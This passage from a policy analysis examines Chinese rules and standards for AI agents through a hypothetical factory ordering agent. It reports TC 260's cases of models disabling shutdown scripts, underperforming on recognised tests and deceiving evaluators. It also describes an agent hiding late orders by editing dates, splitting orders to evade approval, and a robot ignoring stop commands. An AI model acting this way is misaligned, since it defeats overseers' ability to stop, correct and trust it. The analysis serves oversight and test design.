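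Point 11 could lead to firmer duties. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For low-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the government intends to rely on self-assessment, reporting, the platforms' own rules and industry self-regulation.

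The ordering agent could fall on either side. It works in office software, but its orders may start a furnace, and a regulator could well treat steelmaking as a key industry. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) covers a draft standard on classifying and grading the security risks of AI applications, which may help to settle such cases. The opinions also support mandatory standards in fields such as health care, transport, media and public security, but manufacturing is not among the examples.

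Point 17 does cover manufacturing, though. It promotes agents that continually optimise scheduling, resource allocation and process coordination, and that connect to machine tools, robots and production lines. The stated benefits are more efficient management, better quality and lower costs. As in the steel documents, nobody has to compare what an agent optimises with the results the factory needs.

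ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a voluntary convention on agents in November. Its eight measures include stronger security, better internal oversight and faster deployment in manufacturing. The measure on protecting users concerns privacy and consumer rights, and none of the eight mentions the user's power to make the final decision.

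### Seven standards for connecting agents

The national standards on agents are the GB/Z 185-2026 series, *Artificial Intelligence — Agent Interconnection*. Agents from different vendors often can't find each other, verify each other's identities or exchange tasks, and the series gives them common ways to do so.

Sources disagree on whether the agent interconnection series has seven parts or eight. Science and Technology Daily's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026) reports eight but names only seven subjects. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026), an official explanation, lists seven. The national standards administration also announced seven at a press conference on 26 June, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*.

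The number eight probably comes from the approval notice of 22 May. The law firm Han Kun lists it in *新法规目录* (2026), its monthly catalogue of new rules, as approving eight guiding technical documents, of which it names only Part 1 of the series. A notice can approve unrelated documents together, so the eighth most likely belongs to something else. The series has seven parts:

| Part | Subject | What it could mean for the ordering agent |
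|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overall architecture | Where the agent, its user and its tools fit |
| 2 | Identity codes | A code that no other agent has |
| 3 | Identity management | An account and credentials that somebody can suspend |
| 4 | Description | A statement that it can create production orders |
| 5 | Discovery | How it finds a supplier's sales agent |
| 6 | Interaction | How the two agents, or a larger group, exchange messages |
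| 7 | Tool calls | How it sends an order to the factory's software |

Before two agents interact, each must authenticate the other's identity, and the result helps determine what each may access. An assessor could test this by sending a request from an unregistered agent and checking whether the ordering agent refuses it. This is a requirement on the system, but it has little legal force because GB/Z documents are only guidance, and a factory may run an agent that has no identity code.

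### Does a traceable identity amount to oversight?

Officials claim traceability as one of the main benefits of the series. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (Zhao, 2026), a report based on information from the market regulator, mentions unified authentication and tracing throughout the process. Separate identities do make mistakes easier to trace. Suppose ten agents share one account in a factory's ordering software, and a planner finds an order for 5,000 brackets that nobody needs. The record shows only the shared account, so any of the ten could have placed it. If each agent had its own identity, the planner could quickly find the one that placed the order.

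But the planner finds it afterwards, and an identity check would not have prevented the order. An identity check also would not stop an agent from hiding overdue orders by changing their due dates. The agent has a valid identity and permission to edit dates, so it passes every check.

The best argument for counting identity as oversight is that somebody can withdraw it. MIIT describes procedures for suspending, reactivating and revoking an agent's identity, and others would probably refuse to deal with an agent that lacks one. Withdrawing an identity can therefore stop an agent, but only slowly and incompletely. The registration service that issues identities presumably also suspends them, so the planner would have to apply to it. If that took four hours, the agent would issue another 125 orders in the meantime. A suspended agent might also keep using tools inside the factory that don't check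 its identity.

A trace is also limited by what the log records. The planner would want it to show what the agent was told to do, which tool it called and what it changed. In *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*, a Xinhua report from July 2026, Liu Xiangang of the China Electronics Standardization Institute lists auditing and transactions among the basic standards for agents that still have to be written. Until the auditing standard exists, vendors that promise traceability can keep very different records.

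Identity is still necessary when agents from several companies work together, because a factory can't block a supplier's faulty agent if it can't tell that agent from the others. But oversight also requires someone to monitor the agents and a way to stop them.

### How TC 260 describes loss of control

The cybersecurity committee TC 260 has described how a model can escape control more fully than the other Chinese bodies have. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) follows versions from 2024 and 2025. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. The government issued the framework at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in September, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

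Under "behaviour that deviates from expectations", TC 260 warns that a model may break rules to complete a task or reach a goal. It may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators or refuse instructions. A box describes reported cases in which models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. In other cases, models recognised a test and did worse on purpose, or hid what they had done, to get a better evaluation. TC 260 concludes that such behaviour calls into question whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety evaluations are valid.

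These are the behaviours that a test with a tempting shortcut would check for, and no other Chinese document considered here describes them so directly. TC 260 separately lists misread intentions and hijacked goals among the risks of agents. It comes closest to addressing the training objective when it warns, in a passage on bias, that developers may bring in their own preferences, deliberately or not, when they choose features and set weights. That warning could apply to a reward that favours young, fast pickers, but not to the dispatcher's neglect of late orders, because lateness is not a form of unfairness.

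Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider fears about runaway agents overstated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and permissions, or shut it down. This is largely right for a factory agent, provided that the agent cannot alter these controls. If the ordering software rejects any order above 100,000 yuan, the agent cannot place a larger one, whatever its objective. A shutdown script in a folder that the agent can edit gives much less protection, as the cases in TC 260's box show. The experts' argument therefore supports writing standards for permissions and shutdown.

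#### Five documents, one of them binding

The framework is advice intended to build agreement on good practice. TC 260 also publishes "practice guides", which companies can easily mistake for standards. The foreword to *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the security of AI applications, describes these guides as standards-related technical documents that spread knowledge and offer practical guidance.

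One draft practice guide has "security requirements" in its title, but MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) describes it as recommending safeguards, including identity checks and access control, for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. The consultation lasted two weeks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements*.

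| TC 260 document | Stage | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Study of security standards for industrial embodied AI | Published March 2026 | None, as a research report |
| Security guidelines for deploying and using agents | Issued 1 July 2026 | Advice |
| Practice guide on interaction between agents | Consultation closed 12 August 2026 | Advice, once final |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Issued September 2026 | Advice |
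| Basic security requirements for agent applications | Planned | Mandatory, once in force |

The July guidelines are the most relevant of these to a factory today, because Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* describes them as addressing organisations that deploy or use agents based on large models. That includes a factory that runs an ordering agent, even if it bought the agent from someone else.

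The planned mandatory standard could change far more. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) is the notice that started the project on 27 June. It allows 18 months, so the project would finish in late December 2027, a few weeks after the EU's duties for worker-management systems begin. The CAC is in charge, TC 260 runs the work, and China Mobile is among the drafters.

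In *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), the newspaper People's Posts and Telecommunications reports that the drafters of China's planned mandatory national standard on AI agent safety want technical requirements that companies can implement and testers can check. It lists misused tools, uncontrolled permissions and departures from the user's intention among the dangers. If the standard required a working stop command, China would have a binding requirement that agent systems include a means of control.

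However, it will focus on agents that serve the public, so an agent that only the factory's planners use may fall outside it. An agent that takes customer orders through a website would more likely be covered. A factory could also benefit indirectly if it buys a product that the vendor also offers to the public, and the vendor keeps the same safeguards in both versions.

The notice also includes projects to revise mandatory safety standards for milling machines, saws and air compressors. Some of these standards date from 2005. In China, as in Europe, binding rules for machines came decades before any for the software that determines what the machines should make.

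### Robots and embodied AI

Embodied AI puts a model inside a physical machine, such as a robot, that learns, senses its surroundings and acts on them. *工业具身智能安全标准化研究*, the TC 260 research report from March 2026, is devoted to its industrial use. China also has a 2026 standard system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, with a branch for safety and ethics. Like the 2024 guide to AI standards, this system is only a plan for future standards, so it does not require robot makers to fit a stop function.

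Framework 3.0 warns that a robot may injure somebody because its model invents a fact, its sensors misidentify an object, its control algorithm has a flaw or its hardware fails. It also covers groups of machines, such as those in smart warehouses and on production lines. There, one machine out of control, a flaw in how the machines coordinate, or behaviour that emerges only in the group can lead to a chain of accidents.

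This warning applies to the dispatcher's shortcut through the walkway, which an inspector who tests one truck at a time would miss. But the framework identifies the risk without requiring anyone to test the fleet as a whole.

China's first industry standard for testing embodied AI took effect on 1 June 2026, and work on guidelines for industrial embodied intelligence began in July. How such a test treats a stop command matters a great deal for human control. Suppose a benchmark asks two robots to carry 200 boxes each, and a tester orders each robot to stop during 20 of its attempts. Both robots deliver 171 of the other 180 boxes. Robot A obeys every stop command, while robot B ignores them all and delivers 19 of those 20 boxes.

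| How the benchmark scores a stop command | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Only a delivered box counts | 171 of 200 (85.5%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| A safe halt counts, and a delivery does not | 191 of 200 (95.5%) | 171 of 200 (85.5%) |

Under the first scoring rule, the robot that ignores people scores almost ten percentage points higher, which gives developers who train for the ranking a reason to build more like it. If the benchmark never gives a stop command, the two robots get the same score. A buyer who sees a high score should therefore ask whether the testers interrupted the robot and what they counted as success when they did. "Safe halt" also needs a definition, because a humanoid robot that loses power may fall on someone.

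### Trying the documents on an ordering agent

Suppose the ordering agent works in a Chinese factory where only the planners use it, and no regulator has placed the factory in a sensitive sector.

| Document | Logging | Stopping | Testing before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 opinions (policy) | Explore traceability in key uses | The user has the final say | Self-assessment, if the use is low-risk |
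| GB/Z 185-2026 (guidance) | A unique identity for each agent | Suspension of the identity | Verification at registration |
| Framework 3.0 (advice) | Warns that opaque models make faults hard to trace | AI stays under human control | Describes behaviours worth testing |
| Planned mandatory standard | No text yet | No text yet | No text yet |

None of these documents currently obliges the factory to log, stop or test anything. A contract could impose firmer duties, for example by citing the China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025), a voluntary association standard.

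For every order, a useful log would record the instruction, the version of the agent, the tool it called, the old and new values, and any person who approved or cancelled the order. The old values matter most, because without them a reviewer can't tell that the agent has moved a due date. The agent should not be able to edit the log.

**Stopping.** The planner is the obvious person to stop the agent, but needs a stop command that works. The factory's IT staff can also withdraw the agent's access to the ordering software, which is quicker than suspending its identity and works even if the agent doesn't respond to commands. AIIA, a Chinese AI industry alliance, reports that companies already pilot one type of agent in manufacturing on internal networks with minimal permissions. This caution is sensible because such agents can run system commands and open files. Stopping the agent does not cancel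 its recent orders. If it places 31 orders an hour, a planner who notices a fault after two hours has 62 to review, and some of the parts may already have been made.

**Testing.** TC 260 warns that models may recognise a test, which is a reason to run the agent on a copy of the real ordering software, with realistic customers and delays. A good test case would use the boundaries in point 6. Orders above 100,000 yuan need a planner's approval, which may take a day, and the agent has instructions to avoid late deliveries. It could split a 240,000-yuan order into three orders of 80,000 yuan and issue them immediately. Each order is within its authorisation, so neither an identity check nor the spending limit would stop it.

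A tester could give the agent 300 large orders due the next morning, first with approval taking a minute and then with approval taking a day. If the agent splits 6 orders in the first run and 45 in the second, the rate rises from 2% to 15%, and the agent is avoiding the planner when approval is slow. The factory can then apply the limit to each customer's total for the day instead of to each order, and run the test again.
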